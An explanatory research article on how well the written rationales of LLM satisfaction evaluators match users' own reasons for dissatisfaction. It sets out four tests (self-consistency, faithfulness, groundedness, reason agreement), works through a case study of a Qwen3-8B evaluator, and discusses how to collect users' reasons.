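# How well the explanations of LLM evaluators match users' stated reasons for dissatisfaction

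## What an evaluator's explanation can be right or wrong about

An LLM evaluator, also called an LLM judge, is a large language model prompted or trained to score the responses of another system, usually a chat assistant. Most evaluators score general qualities such as correctness or fluency. A newer kind estimates how satisfied the user was with the answer.

Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, treat dissatisfaction as a user's reaction to a response they perceive as failing their intent, preferences or needs. Even a fluent and accurate response can provoke it. For example, a short recommendation may please someone who likes direct answers and annoy someone who wanted the steps spelled out.

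Few users say whether they are satisfied, even when asked. Cider Chat, a coding assistant, shows thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside every response, but according to *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), developers used them on about 200 responses, or 0.6% of the total, spread over 2% of conversations. An evaluator can score every response, including those no user has seen. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) built theirs, described in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, to compare candidate models before recruiting people to try them.

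How accurate the estimates appear depends heavily on whether they are checked against outside reviewers or the users themselves. In *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025), a DeepSeek model scored user satisfaction in coding conversations on a five-point scale, and the researchers' manual review agreed with it in over 87% of cases. But the reviewers were also inferring satisfaction from outside, partly from words such as "don't" or a thank-you in the next message, so the figure measures agreement between two outside readings. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) compared four LLM judges with users' own verdicts on the output of a personalised research tool, and the result was much worse. The judges had the same papers and highlights as the users, plus six worked examples, but they predicted likes and dislikes no better than a rule that always guesses the more common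 answer.

Satisfaction evaluators often return an explanation along with a score. The one Wang and colleagues built gives a score from 1 to 5, a reason label, and a free-text rationale of two to four sentences that explains the score. The label is one of five: insufficient detail, insufficient diversity, failure to satisfy the requirement, unusable, or other. Turns that users scored 3 or lower counted as dissatisfied, and for each of these the users chose a reason from the same list.

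A product team can learn only that something went wrong from a score of 2. People act on the label and the rationale because these seem to identify the problem. But a reader can interpret one short sentence of rationale as a claim about the score, the evaluator, the response or the user, and it may be true of some of these and false of others.

### Four tests of one rationale

Suppose a user asks an assistant to plan a weekend in Lyon for two, by train, for no more than €400. The assistant proposes a hotel, two restaurants and a museum, at a total of €520, and gives no train times. The user scores the response 2 and picks "failure to satisfy the requirement" as the reason. The evaluator also scores it 2, but gives the label "insufficient detail" and the rationale "The plan lacks timetables, so the user could not follow it as written."

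*Self-consistency* means that the rationale supports the same evaluator's score. The Lyon rationale passes, since a plan that nobody could follow deserves a low mark. Checking this doesn't require a user. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, gave a separate model the response, the criterion, the evaluator's critique and its verdict, and asked whether the critique supported the verdict. In seven of eight settings, consistency was higher when the evaluator gave its verdict before writing the critique than when it wrote the critique first. This is a reason to be a little wary of the measure, because a critique written to fit a finished verdict may merely rationalise that verdict.

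A rationale is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the score. Nobody can tell by reading the Lyon rationale whether it is faithful. The missing timetables may have lowered the score, but the evaluator might have written the same sentence if the cause had been the budget or the brevity of the answer. There are both theoretical and experimental reasons for doubt. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that a language model produces its explanation by the same process as its prediction, without access to any information about how that process ran. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier studies in which hints in the prompt influenced models' answers, but the models' written reasoning left the hints out. To find out whether the Lyon rationale is faithful, someone would have to change the plan, for instance by adding timetables, and see whether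 the score changes.

*Groundedness* means that the flaw named in the rationale is present in the response. A checker needs the request and the response, but not the user's opinion or the evaluator's workings. The Lyon plan contains no train times, so the rationale passes. Judging their absence to be a flaw, though, depends on what the user asked for, since someone who meant to drive would not need them. Evaluators do fail this test. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review of medical uses, warns that they may misdescribe the responses they score, fabricate flaws, or alter the definition of the task.

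*Reason agreement* means that the label or the rationale names the reason the user stated. Neither does in the Lyon output, because the user complained about an unmet requirement and the evaluator about detail. The label and rationale can also disagree with each other. An evaluator might choose "failure to satisfy the requirement" and then describe a requirement the user never made. This happened in one case that Wang and colleagues print, where the user wanted an anniversary gift and the rationale dealt with travel and language learning.

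Reason agreement requires an evaluator's reasoning to match the user's. It is easy to confuse with plausibility, a term from explainable AI research that Herrewijnen and colleagues define as how convincing an explanation appears, or how well it aligns with human reasoning. Researchers usually measure plausibility by asking people to rate explanations, or by comparing the explanations with ones that people wrote. Those people may not share the user's reasons. Most readers would find the sentence about timetables plausible, but they did not have the user's €400 budget. Saito and colleagues also point to several studies in which the emotions that outside annotators perceived often did not match what users felt.

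### Why passing one test says little about the others

The four tests are independent, so passing three does not guarantee passing the fourth. The rows below show this with small changes to the Lyon case. In each row, the user gives a score of 2 because they think the plan breaks the budget, and the evaluator's explanation fails only one test.

| Evaluator's output | What lay behind it | Self-consistent? | Faithful? | Grounded? | User's reason? |
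|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 2: "The plan gives no train times." | The missing times lowered the score. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score 2: "The plan costs more than €400." | The brevity of the answer lowered the score. | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Score 4: "The plan costs more than €400." | The overspend cost the plan its fifth point. | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Score 2: "The plan costs more than €400." | The plan costs €380. User and evaluator both added it up wrongly. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

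Real evaluators also fail in these ways, though the failures are seldom as clear-cut. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) compares LLM judges with expert graders on students' mathematics. In two of its worked cases, the judge identifies the student's key error but still gives too many points.

The best evidence that self-consistency guarantees little comes from *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026). In this study, LLM evaluators chose the better of two responses and gave reasons. Human annotators then read a sample of the rationales, without seeing the request or the responses, and said which response each rationale favoured. Where the evaluator's choice was wrong, judged against a human label, the annotators inferred the evaluator's choice from 87% of the rationales and the right choice from 2%. Evaluators also rank differently on self-consistency than on how much of the human reasoning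 their rationales cover. By an automatic measure, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the most self-consistent of twelve models, at 86.9%, but Claude Sonnet 4's rationales covered the most human reasoning, even though its self-consistency was only 70.9%. The study used paid annotators comparing pairs of responses, not users with a complaint, so its results apply to user satisfaction only by analogy.

An evaluator can give an accurate score and still explain it badly. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) built pairs of answers in which one answer contained a planted error, and asked seven evaluators which was better. For the correct verdicts only, they had another model check whether the rationale identified the relevant error or point of comparison rather than just restating the verdict. On a hard subset, the share that did so ranged from 44% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 92% for Claude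 Haiku 4.5. The samples were small (the interval for the lower figure runs from 11% to 78%), so the ranking means little, but some correct verdicts plainly came without the right reason. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) gives a similar example using human reasons. Two models preferred the same piece of creative writing, but one offered remarks like "better plot" and scored 8.3% for agreement with a human checklist of three points, while the other identified all three.

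### Which use needs which test

An engineer who is debugging an evaluator needs its explanations to be faithful. Suppose the Lyon score was low because the answer was short. If the engineer trusts the rationale and rewrites the evaluator's instructions about timetables, the evaluator will still give short answers low scores. Herrewijnen and colleagues write that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." A faithful rationale is useful for debugging even if it names a reason that no user would give, because the engineer is looking for the evaluator's bad reasons.

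Their warning seems too strong when explanations are used to find flaws in responses, because what matters then is groundedness. If the plan has no train times, someone can add them, even if their absence didn't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues had evaluators write feedback on a model's answers to medical and scientific questions and let the model revise once. A separate model scored the revised answers higher in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. For the revisions to help, the feedback had only to identify something worth fixing, and did not need to describe accurately how the evaluator reached its scores.

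Fixing a real flaw may not solve the user's problem. Arunkumar (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied explanations of refused requests, including a public housing application from a family that had too much in assets and already owned a suitable home. Either fact was enough to disqualify them. A language model correctly cited the assets but didn't mention the home, so a family that acted on the explanation would have been refused again. Where several independent rules each forbade a request, checking whether the cited reasons were correct separated useful explanations from useless ones no better than chance. LLM judges did little better when asked whether the reasons were correct, because they passed nearly everything. A strong judge did catch the failures when asked whether acting on the explanation would work. Similarly, adding timetables to the €520 Lyon plan would improve it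 but leave it €120 over budget.

A team that wants to report what users complain about needs reason agreement, and the other tests cannot replace it. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports such complaints about models that converse by speech. It sorts 621 cases of dissatisfaction into 25 categories, and 56.7% of the feedback mentions at least one of three conversational problems, such as a misunderstood intent, that existing benchmarks do not adequately capture. If an evaluator had supplied the reasons instead of people, the percentages could have been wrong even if every reason named a real flaw in the response. In the Lyon case, the team would read that its users want more detail and would start making longer plans that cost too much.

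Self-consistency is not enough for any of these uses. It is useful as an easy first check, because if a rationale contradicts its own score, at least one of the two needs rechecking. Measuring it requires no users and no experiments on the evaluator, so it is tempting to report it instead of the tests that do.

Reason agreement also has a limit, because users may be mistaken about what caused their dissatisfaction. The Lyon traveller may have disliked the assistant's curt tone from the start and chosen the budget because the list had no entry for tone. People also explain the same decision in different ways, as Herrewijnen and colleagues note. This hardly matters for a tally of complaints, which only records the reasons users gave. But a team that wants happier users needs to know the cause, so it would have to make the assistant keep to the budget and then see whether the scores rise.

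## A satisfaction evaluator that leaned towards "insufficient detail"

Wang and colleagues published an evaluator in May 2026 whose explanations for low scores often differed from the users' own reasons. The researchers mainly wanted to predict the scores, but in an appendix they also compare the evaluator's explanations with the reasons users had chosen. The explanations tended towards "insufficient detail", including when the user had complained that the response failed to meet the requirement.

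### The conversations behind it

Wang and colleagues recruited 115 native Chinese speakers, many of them students, who had all used LLM assistants before. Each participant filled in a profile of their habits and preferences, then held about 16 conversations with an assistant to plan meals, a gift, a trip or a way to learn a skill. Before each conversation, they read a task background with details such as the occasion for the gift or the length of the trip. They were told to follow their own needs as well as this background, and to aim for a plan they could use.

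These 1,833 conversations come from a collection that *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng et al., 2025) had already described. The assistant was a model picked at random from the GPT series, Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek V3, and participants did not know which one. It started with only a basic description of the scenario, so it could learn the task's requirements and the user's tastes only from what the user typed. The evaluator was later given both the requirements and the user's tastes.

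After each conversation, participants scored each of the assistant's turns from 1 to 5. The 8,060 scores averaged 4.23. For the 1,261 turns that scored 3 or lower (about 16%), participants also picked one primary reason from the list of five, with no space to explain it in their own words. On the questionnaire, a 3 meant "neutral", so some of these reasons for dissatisfaction may come from people who would not have called themselves dissatisfied.

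### How the evaluator reaches a score

The evaluator is Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, used with two prompts and no extra training. To judge a user's gift conversations, for example, the model first reads the same user's conversations about recipes, travel and skills, along with the scores and the reasons for the low ones. From these it writes a short memory of the user. The prompt lists the old turns grouped by score, and the model has to compare neighbouring groups to describe what separates this user's 3s from their 4s and their 4s from their 5s. The memory also covers how strictly the user marks, which requirements set them apart from other people, what format they like, and what they wanted in each kind of task. The model is not given the ratings from the gift conversations, because it has to predict them.

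The second prompt deals with one response at a time. It contains the memory, the profile, the task background and the five messages before the response, and it takes the model through three decisions:

1. Does the response reach this user's threshold for a 4? If it does not answer the question, clearly ignores constraints or helps too little, it gets a 1, 2 or 3.
2. If it does reach a 4, does it also reach this user's threshold for a 5?
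3. Which label fits best: one of the five reasons, or "satisfied"?

The prompt lists the labels without defining them, so the model has to infer the difference between "insufficient detail" and "failure to satisfy the requirement."

The model must give a score, then a label, then a rationale, which the prompt calls an analysis. Language models generate text in order, so the score and label are already fixed when the model starts writing the analysis. (The model may have reasoned about the response before answering, since Qwen3-8B has a mode for that, but the paper does not report which mode the researchers used.) The analysis must explain whether the response passes the user's thresholds and why the response got its final score. The prompt does not require the model to identify what the user would complain about first, so an analysis can follow the instructions perfectly and still omit the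 user's main reason for dissatisfaction.

Putting the score first is still sensible for an evaluator used mainly for scoring. When Zhang and colleagues varied the order, giving the verdict first produced the most accurate verdicts in five of eight settings, judged against the majority view of three stronger models. They suggest that when a weaker evaluator writes its critique first, mistakes in the critique can lead to a wrong verdict. Their results give reason to expect that the rationale will fit the score, but not that it will match the user's reasons for dissatisfaction.

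The last step, calibration, corrects for users who rate generously or harshly. The evaluator ranks all of a user's turns in the scenario by the score it gave them, then replaces those scores so that their distribution matches the user's past ratings. A turn's new score is *F*⁻¹((*r* + 0.5)/*n*), where *n* is the number of turns, *r* is the turn's rank starting from 0 for the lowest, and *F*⁻¹ converts a position in the ranking into the score at the same position among the user's past ratings. For example, if a user gave a 3 to 10% of past turns, a 4 to 30% and a 5 to 60%, then out of 20 new turns, the two lowest become 3s, the next six become 4s and the top twelve become 5s.

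Calibration changes the score but leaves the label and rationale as the model wrote them. A response can therefore end up with a score of 3, the label "satisfied" and a rationale full of praise. This output would fail a self-consistency test even though the model's original answer was coherent, so anyone checking these rationales against scores needs the uncalibrated scores.

### How well the scores match users' ratings

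Wang and colleagues tested the evaluator on 6,474 turns from 90 users and report two main measures, quadratic weighted kappa and the F1 score. Quadratic weighted kappa measures agreement on the 1–5 scale beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. It penalises a miss by the square of its distance, so mistaking a 5 for a 2 counts nine times as much as mistaking it for a 4. The F1 score measures how well an evaluator identifies dissatisfied turns. It combines precision (the share of flagged turns on which the user was dissatisfied) with recall (the share of dissatisfied turns that the evaluator flagged), and is high only when both are high.

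| Method | Weighted kappa | F1 on dissatisfied turns |
|---|---|---|
| Small classifiers trained on the ratings (best of two on each measure) | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| Generic LLM judges without user history (best of five on each measure) | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Score of the user's most similar past turn | 0.30 | 0.24 |
| Evaluator with user memory and calibration | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The evaluator beat every alternative, but the alternatives were weak. If users were dissatisfied with 16% of the test turns, as in the full collection, flagging every turn would give an F1 of 0.27, and the best generic judge did only slightly better. Copying the score of a similar past turn, without judging the new response, gives a kappa of 0.30, so much of the agreement may come from knowing how a person tends to score.

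Memory accounted for most of the improvement. On a subset of 20 users, Qwen3-8B without memory had a kappa of 0.07 and an F1 of 0.05. Adding memory raised these to 0.28 and 0.35, and calibration raised them to 0.34 and 0.41. Replacing Qwen3-8B with GPT-5.4-mini raised kappa further to 0.42 but barely changed F1. A stronger model might also be better at naming users' reasons for dissatisfaction, but the case study covers only Qwen3-8B.

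The low F1 also affects the explanations, because the evaluator labels any dissatisfied turn it misses "satisfied" and gives no reason. Wang and colleagues define a measure of how often this happens but don't report its value. If precision and recall were equal, both would be about 37%, and nearly two thirds of the dissatisfied turns would get no explanation. The evaluator could have caught half of the dissatisfied turns with the same F1, but then about seven in ten of its flags would have been false alarms, each giving a reason for dissatisfaction the user hadn't expressed. (These figures use the calibrated scores. The labels depend on the uncalibrated ones, which did somewhat worse on the 20-user subset.) A count of the evaluator's labels would therefore misrepresent users' complaints to some extent, even if every dissatisfied turn it caught had the right reason.

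Wang and colleagues then used the evaluator as a fixed judge of seven newer models, each of which wrote replacement responses for the same 300 turns. The predicted share of dissatisfied turns ranged from 1.3% for Kimi K2.6 to 13.7% for MiniMax M2.7. The ranking uses only the evaluator's scores. It would be hard to learn much from its reasons, because Kimi K2.6 had about four low-scoring turns and MiniMax M2.7 about 41. No users rated these responses or chose reasons that could be compared with the evaluator's labels.

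### What the explanations named

For the case study, Wang and colleagues read saved outputs of the Qwen3-8B evaluator. Every output had a rationale, and most named something concrete, such as missing budget information or a weak structure. They write that on turns users had scored low, the evaluator often correctly detected dissatisfaction but tended to give "insufficient detail" as the reason. They describe three recurring patterns and print one shortened example of each.

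The evaluator's score and reason sometimes matched the user's. In the printed example, both gave a score of 3 and chose "insufficient detail", and the rationale listed missing information about lodging, transport and timetables.

More commonly, the evaluator named a real weakness that wasn't the user's main complaint. One user gave a score of 2 for "failure to satisfy the requirement". The evaluator gave a 3 for "insufficient detail", citing the lack of a budget, prices and a concrete itinerary. This rationale is grounded but fails on reason agreement.

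It is hard to be sure what the user's main complaint was, though, because the user picked a category without writing which requirement the response had failed. If the user had asked for a plan within a budget, the missing prices might have been the failure, and the user and the evaluator would have made the same complaint under different labels. Wang and colleagues had the full conversation and judged that the rationale missed the main issue, and they may well be right. But because neither label was defined, the mismatch is weaker evidence than one between two written complaints would be.

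In the remaining pattern, the evaluator's rationale was unrelated to the user's request. In the printed example, the anniversary gift request mentioned earlier, the rationale discussed travel and language learning. The user rated the response 2 and the evaluator rated it 3, both for "failure to satisfy the requirement", so comparing only the labels would count the case as a success. A reader has to compare the rationale with the request to see that the evaluator had described requirements from other conversations.

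### How memory contaminates a rationale

Wang and colleagues trace the stray requirements to the user memory, and the design of their test makes this kind of error likely. To keep the evaluator from seeing the answers, they build the memory for a gift conversation only from the user's conversations about recipes, travel and skills, so every task-specific observation in it is about some other task. The judging prompt then includes an instruction to consider the user's specific requirements, and the model has to filter out irrelevant ones, such as a wish for language practice when the user is choosing an anniversary present. A product that remembered the user's earlier gift requests might make this mistake less often.

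Assistants with long-term memory have the same problem. In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "cross-domain leakage" for cases where a memory from one part of a user's life inappropriately influences a response about another. They gave 18 models questions along with sets of memories, some of them irrelevant to the question, and the median model failed on 53% of these samples. That figure overstates how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because the researchers built the test by searching for combinations that made models fail. The test also involved answering users rather than scoring answers. Still, the results show that many models, including strong ones, have difficulty ignoring a memory once it is in the prompt.

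This evaluator's scores were close to useless without the memory, so removing it is not a good option. A milder remedy is to organize the memory differently. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) sorted memories by domain instead of putting them in one long list, and their best format reduced leakage by 8.8% on average across seven models. The gain for a satisfaction evaluator might be even smaller, since the memory that Wang and colleagues use already keeps task-specific observations under a separate heading. The model could also use the memory when it scores but not when it writes the rationale. That would keep out requirements that don't belong to the task, but also any personal preference that did explain the user's reaction.

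### How much weight the case study can bear

Wang and colleagues do not report how many outputs they read, how many fell into each pattern, or whether more than one person sorted them, so "more common" could mean slightly more common or ten times as common. Their remark that the evaluator often recognised dissatisfaction is also in some tension with its F1 of 0.37, because with that score it could have caught most of the dissatisfied turns only by raising many false alarms.

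The claim that the evaluator leaned towards "insufficient detail" depends on how often users chose that reason themselves. If the evaluator gave this label to 60% of dissatisfied turns, it would be overusing it if users chose it for 30% of those turns, but not if they also chose it for 60%. The paper gives neither the distribution of users' reasons nor a confusion matrix, a table counting the evaluator's labels for each reason users stated. Both should be easy to produce, since the researchers had a reason for every low rating and a saved output for every turn they tested. They also link to a public repository of code and data. If the release includes the reason field, anyone can count the users' choices, though a confusion matrix would also require the evaluator's outputs.

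The closest published substitute comes from the 2025 paper on the same collection, which covers 2,124 conversations with 146 people. At the end of each conversation, participants rated the assistant from 0 to 2 for detail, practical utility and diversity. They gave less than full marks for utility in 41% of conversations, for detail in 32% and for diversity in 31%. Utility fell short more often than detail, and diversity almost as often, which makes it more plausible that an evaluator that cites insufficient detail most of the time would be wrong. But these ratings cannot replace a count of the reasons for dissatisfied turns, because they cover whole conversations, including ones the user liked, and none of the three corresponds to "failure to satisfy the requirement".

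The users' own choices may lean towards detail as well. The questionnaire described a score of 3 as "neutral with some inspiration but insufficient detail." A participant who chose 3 had thus accepted a description of the problem before being asked what the problem was, and then found almost the same words among the five options. The description could also have worked in the other direction, with a person who merely wanted more detail choosing a 3 because the wording fitted, when they would otherwise have given a 4. (The paper prints the scale in English, so the two phrases may have been less alike in the Chinese that participants presumably read.)

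Research on surveys suggests that this overlap could have affected participants' answers, but not in which direction. *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement* describes work by Schwarz and colleagues on general questions that follow a specific one. People carried the earlier topic over into their next answer when the two questions seemed to belong to different conversations, but avoided repeating themselves when both seemed part of the same one. Participants who had just chosen a 3 might therefore have picked "insufficient detail" again, or felt that they had already covered it and picked something else. The first seems more likely here, because the form asked for the main reason and one option matched the score they had just given. If so, the recorded reasons exaggerate the demand for detail, and the evaluator leaned towards "insufficient detail" more than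 a comparison with those reasons would suggest. The exaggeration could also have contributed to this lean, because the evaluator read users' past reasons when it wrote their memories.

The three printed examples fit this suspicion, though three chosen examples are weak evidence. The user who complained of insufficient detail gave a 3, and the two who complained of an unmet requirement gave a 2. These scores could also differ because a plan that lacks detail usually disappoints users less than one that ignores their request. Comparing the reasons for 3s with the reasons for 1s and 2s would show whether the pattern holds across all 1,261 turns, but not which explanation is right. To separate the two, a second group of users would need to rate the same responses on a scale that doesn't mention detail.

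Even a complete table of labels would not test the written rationales, as the anniversary gift example shows. Wang and colleagues had no written explanations from users to compare the rationales with, so they offer a case study rather than a measurement. They call the rationale an "interpretable byproduct" of the evaluator, useful for diagnosing model behavior and suggesting plausible faults, and say that anyone who wants to use rationales as explanations should first evaluate them with "dedicated human judgments". Their evidence supports this caution and is reason enough not to report the evaluator's labels as users' complaints, but without counts it doesn't show how inaccurate such a report would be.

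## Collecting users' reasons as a reference

To measure how often an evaluator names the right reason, a team first has to ask users for their reasons. A poorly designed form can create or hide a mismatch between users and the evaluator, as the mention of "insufficient detail" in Wang and colleagues' rating scale may have done.

### Choosing the questions

Answers from a closed list are easy to count and compare with an evaluator's labels, but people seldom mention complaints that the list leaves out. Schuman and Presser's *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981) describes an experiment in which Americans named the country's most important problem during the energy shortages of early 1977. About one in five of those who answered in their own words mentioned energy, but almost nobody did when choosing from a list without it. The same can happen with short lists of complaints, such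 as the five options that Wang and colleagues offered or the four in a study at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. On Wang and colleagues' form, a user who found a response too long would have had to choose "unusable" or "other", though excessive length made up 17.2% of the complaints about speech models in *Putting HUMANS first*.

Free text has no such gaps, but it takes users longer, is sometimes too vague to use, and has to be sorted by someone. It also reveals mistakes in the categories people pick. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Users’ Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses*, had people find bad responses in their own recent chats, tick one or more of seven reasons, and then explain the problem in writing. After reading the explanations, two of the researchers moved 14 answers from "other" to a listed category and corrected 11 where the participant had ticked the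 wrong one. These 25 changes are a small share of the roughly 520 ticks in the final data. Participants had read the categories before writing, so their explanations may still echo the list.

It is better to let users tick every reason that applies and then mark which mattered most than to ask for one primary reason, even though a single reason suits an evaluator that gives one label. Kim and colleagues' participants ticked about 1.4 reasons per response. If a form records only one, an evaluator that gives the user's second complaint scores no better than one that gives a problem the user never minded. How often a reason comes up is also a poor guide to how much it matters. The participants complained most often that ChatGPT had misunderstood their intent, but inaccurate information bothered them most, at 6.5 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.1 for shallow or unoriginal content.

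Checking an evaluator that scores single responses requires users' reasons for each response, which one question about the whole conversation doesn't provide. Asking after every turn records reactions while they are fresh, but it interrupts people and may change what they type next. Asking later relies on memory. Kim and colleagues let participants go back 30 days and had to discard conversations that the participants barely remembered. A reasonable compromise is to ask as soon as the conversation ends, with each response on the screen.

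The last choice is whom to ask. Volunteers cost little, but they are few and may be unusual. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, studied a public tool that comments on research papers, and users voted on only 2.5% of its 27,587 comments. Of the 283 downvotes, 41 were for comments on a single paper, because one user downvoted heavily. A team can avoid this by picking turns at random, asking the users involved, and recording how many decline. The sample should include some turns with good scores, because someone who gives a 4 may well have a complaint. In *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025), an AI interviewer questioned people right after they had used a model. Their ratings were much more lenient than their answers and only weakly correlated with them.

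These considerations suggest the following order of questions for each response:

1. How satisfied were you? (The scale runs from "very dissatisfied" to "very satisfied" and mentions no reasons.)
2. What, if anything, was wrong with this response for you? (The user writes freely, and cannot change the answer after seeing the list.)
3. Which of these reasons apply? (The user can tick several, or "none of these".)
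4. Which of them mattered most?
5. What change would have made you give a higher score?

The Lyon traveller would write "€520, I said 400" before learning that the team was interested in detail and diversity. The team would then have a written reason to compare with the rationale and a category to compare with the label. If the written reasons and categories often disagree, the list of categories needs revising. Schuman and Presser recommended writing closed options only after reading people's open answers, and a small pilot would be enough for that. The answer to the fifth question is a claim that the team can test by changing the response.

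### Complaints inside the conversation

Users also complain to the assistant itself, and a team can collect those complaints without questioning anyone. *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models* (Lin, Neville and colleagues, 2024) describes SPUR, an early attempt to do this with a language model. GPT-4 read Bing Copilot conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and listed up to three ways each user had shown satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It then condensed these into ten signs of satisfaction and ten of dissatisfaction. To judge a new conversation, it scored each sign from 0 to 10 and subtracted the dissatisfaction total from the satisfaction total.

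The signs raised GPT-4's F1 score for predicting users' thumbs ratings from 68 to 75, and all twenty correlated with those ratings. They are good evidence that a user was unhappy, but weaker evidence of why. Some of the signs of dissatisfaction are possible reasons, such as errors or an overly complex answer. Others are only symptoms, such as repeating a question or ending the conversation suddenly. The ratings could confirm whether GPT-4 had judged a user's satisfaction correctly, but nobody asked users whether it had identified the right reason. When Lin and colleagues repeated the process on conversations with a booking assistant, eight of the ten signs of dissatisfaction were new, so a team should be wary of borrowing another product's list of reasons.

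A later paper, *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025), labelled every user message after the first in 109 conversations. It sorted negative feedback into four kinds: rephrasing the request, saying that the response was wrong, saying so and correcting it, and asking for something that was missing. In long conversations, more than half of the later messages contained feedback. But a user who rephrases a request or only says "that's wrong" has not given a reason.

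When users ask for something missing from a response, they give a reason for their dissatisfaction. This is probably the easiest complaint to make in a chat, because it gets them what they want. A user who finds the response too long can skim it without complaining. Reasons taken from conversations may therefore exaggerate the demand for detail. If so, using them as a reference would make an evaluator that tends to cite "insufficient detail" look more accurate than it is.

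Many dissatisfied users don't complain in the chat. In about 34% of the cases that Kim and colleagues collected, the user made no further attempt to fix the problem. This was common when ChatGPT had refused to answer or its reasoning was unclear, so a count of complaints in chats would miss many of these cases. Saito and colleagues trained models to detect self-reported dissatisfaction from users' messages. They measured performance with AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing would have scored 17.8%, the share of dissatisfied cases, and the best model scored up to 15 points more, out of a possible 100%. The messages contain some evidence of dissatisfaction, but often not enough to detect it reliably or to explain it.

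Silence can also mean that the user noticed nothing wrong. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) calls a failure invisible if the user did not catch it or react to it. A questionnaire can collect reasons from users who noticed a problem and kept quiet, but not from users who missed it.

### Why outsiders cannot supply the reasons

Annotators can read old conversations and suggest what annoyed the user, but the user may have had other reasons. For *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (Sun, Zhang et al., 2021), 12 experts did this for 20 customer-service chats each. They attributed 36% of the very dissatisfied conversations to a failure to understand the customer's needs, and 43% to the customer not approving of the response. These explanations are plausible, but no customer confirmed them. For the dataset that followed, 40 annotators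 scored thousands of conversations on a scale that defined "very dissatisfied" as the system failing to understand and fulfil the request. They agreed fairly well (kappa 0.57), but the shared definition may explain some of that agreement. The definition also doesn't easily cover a customer whose request was fulfilled rudely.

*Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2024) compared outsiders' ratings with users' own. Fifty-one users brought their own questions to 25 people who acted as search assistants. After each conversation, the users scored every response and the conversation as a whole from 0 to 4. Nine annotators, working in groups of three, then tried to score the conversations from the user's point of view. The median of the three scores matched the user's for 39% of responses and 33% of whole conversations.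 If satisfied and highly satisfied count as the same grade, these figures rise to 68% and 62%.

The annotators then revised their scores and discussed the conversations on which they still differed. Their agreement with one another on whole conversations rose from slightly worse than chance to almost perfect (a kappa of 0.96), but their exact agreement with the users stayed below 40%. The annotators' agreement with one another was therefore very weak evidence of the users' judgments, although such agreement is a common sign of good data.

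Chu and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in 33 conversations where the users' and outside annotators' scores differed by at least two points. In 29 of these the user had given the lower score, so the annotators had mostly missed dissatisfaction. Eight of the 29 users left no explanation. Of the other 21, eight found the assistant's responses too short and three found them too long, which made length the main cause of disagreement. This is plausible, because annotators can't see how much a user is willing to read. Other users objected to slow replies, one-sided answers or an aggressive tone. The proportions are rough, because these are extreme cases and the researchers worked from optional suggestions for improvement.

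Emotions are similarly hard to judge from outside. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compares the emotions that people reported in their own posts with the labels other readers gave them. Kappas ranged from 0 to 0.45. Annotators with a similar background to the writer did only slightly better than the rest. Language models did better than the human annotators on most emotions, so human performance is not a clear upper limit for a model.

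An LLM judge can also agree with outside annotators more often than they agree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), annotators guessed which of two systems a user would find more satisfying. Two annotators gave the same answer for 47% of the pairs, while LLM judges agreed with individual annotators 59% of the time. Part of the difference arose because the annotators called more ties than the judges did. The 59% measures agreement with guesses about users, not with users themselves.

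Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they never observed users' actual reasons for downvoting the 283 comments from the paper-review tool. Instead, they gave Gemini 3 Flash each comment with the text of the paper and had it choose the likely reason from six categories. It attributed 38.5% of the downvotes to false positives (the comment flagged a problem that wasn't there), 17.3% to trivial points and 15.2% to unreasonable requests for detail. The researchers checked 26 of the labels against the papers and agreed with 23.

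Their check supports the model's reading of the comments, which is useful for improving the tool, but it can't confirm the users' motives. A user might downvote a mistaken comment because it is mistaken, or because it is the tenth in a row and they are tired of getting comments. This limit is clearest in the 22.3% of cases that the model labelled as a correct comment the author had dismissed, because that label describes the comment and the vote but not the reason for the vote.

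An LLM evaluator is also an outsider, and reading a user's complaint can change its verdict. Liu and colleagues had a strong model rewrite responses that users had criticised, once using the criticism and once from scratch. In one dataset, a scoring model preferred the version written with the criticism in only 19% of pairs, but this rose to 48% when the scoring model could also read the criticism.

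In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) investigated what models miss without feedback. They planted an error in answers to 500 difficult questions in four ways, which gave 2,000 responses with a known error. Models then tried to improve these responses with or without simulated feedback explaining how to fix the error. Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86% without feedback and 96% with it. Qwen3-8B, the model behind Wang and colleagues' evaluator, fixed under half without feedback and about four fifths with it. On 1,000 real conversations, real feedback raised Gemini's success rate from 70% to 89% and Qwen's from 26% to 53%.

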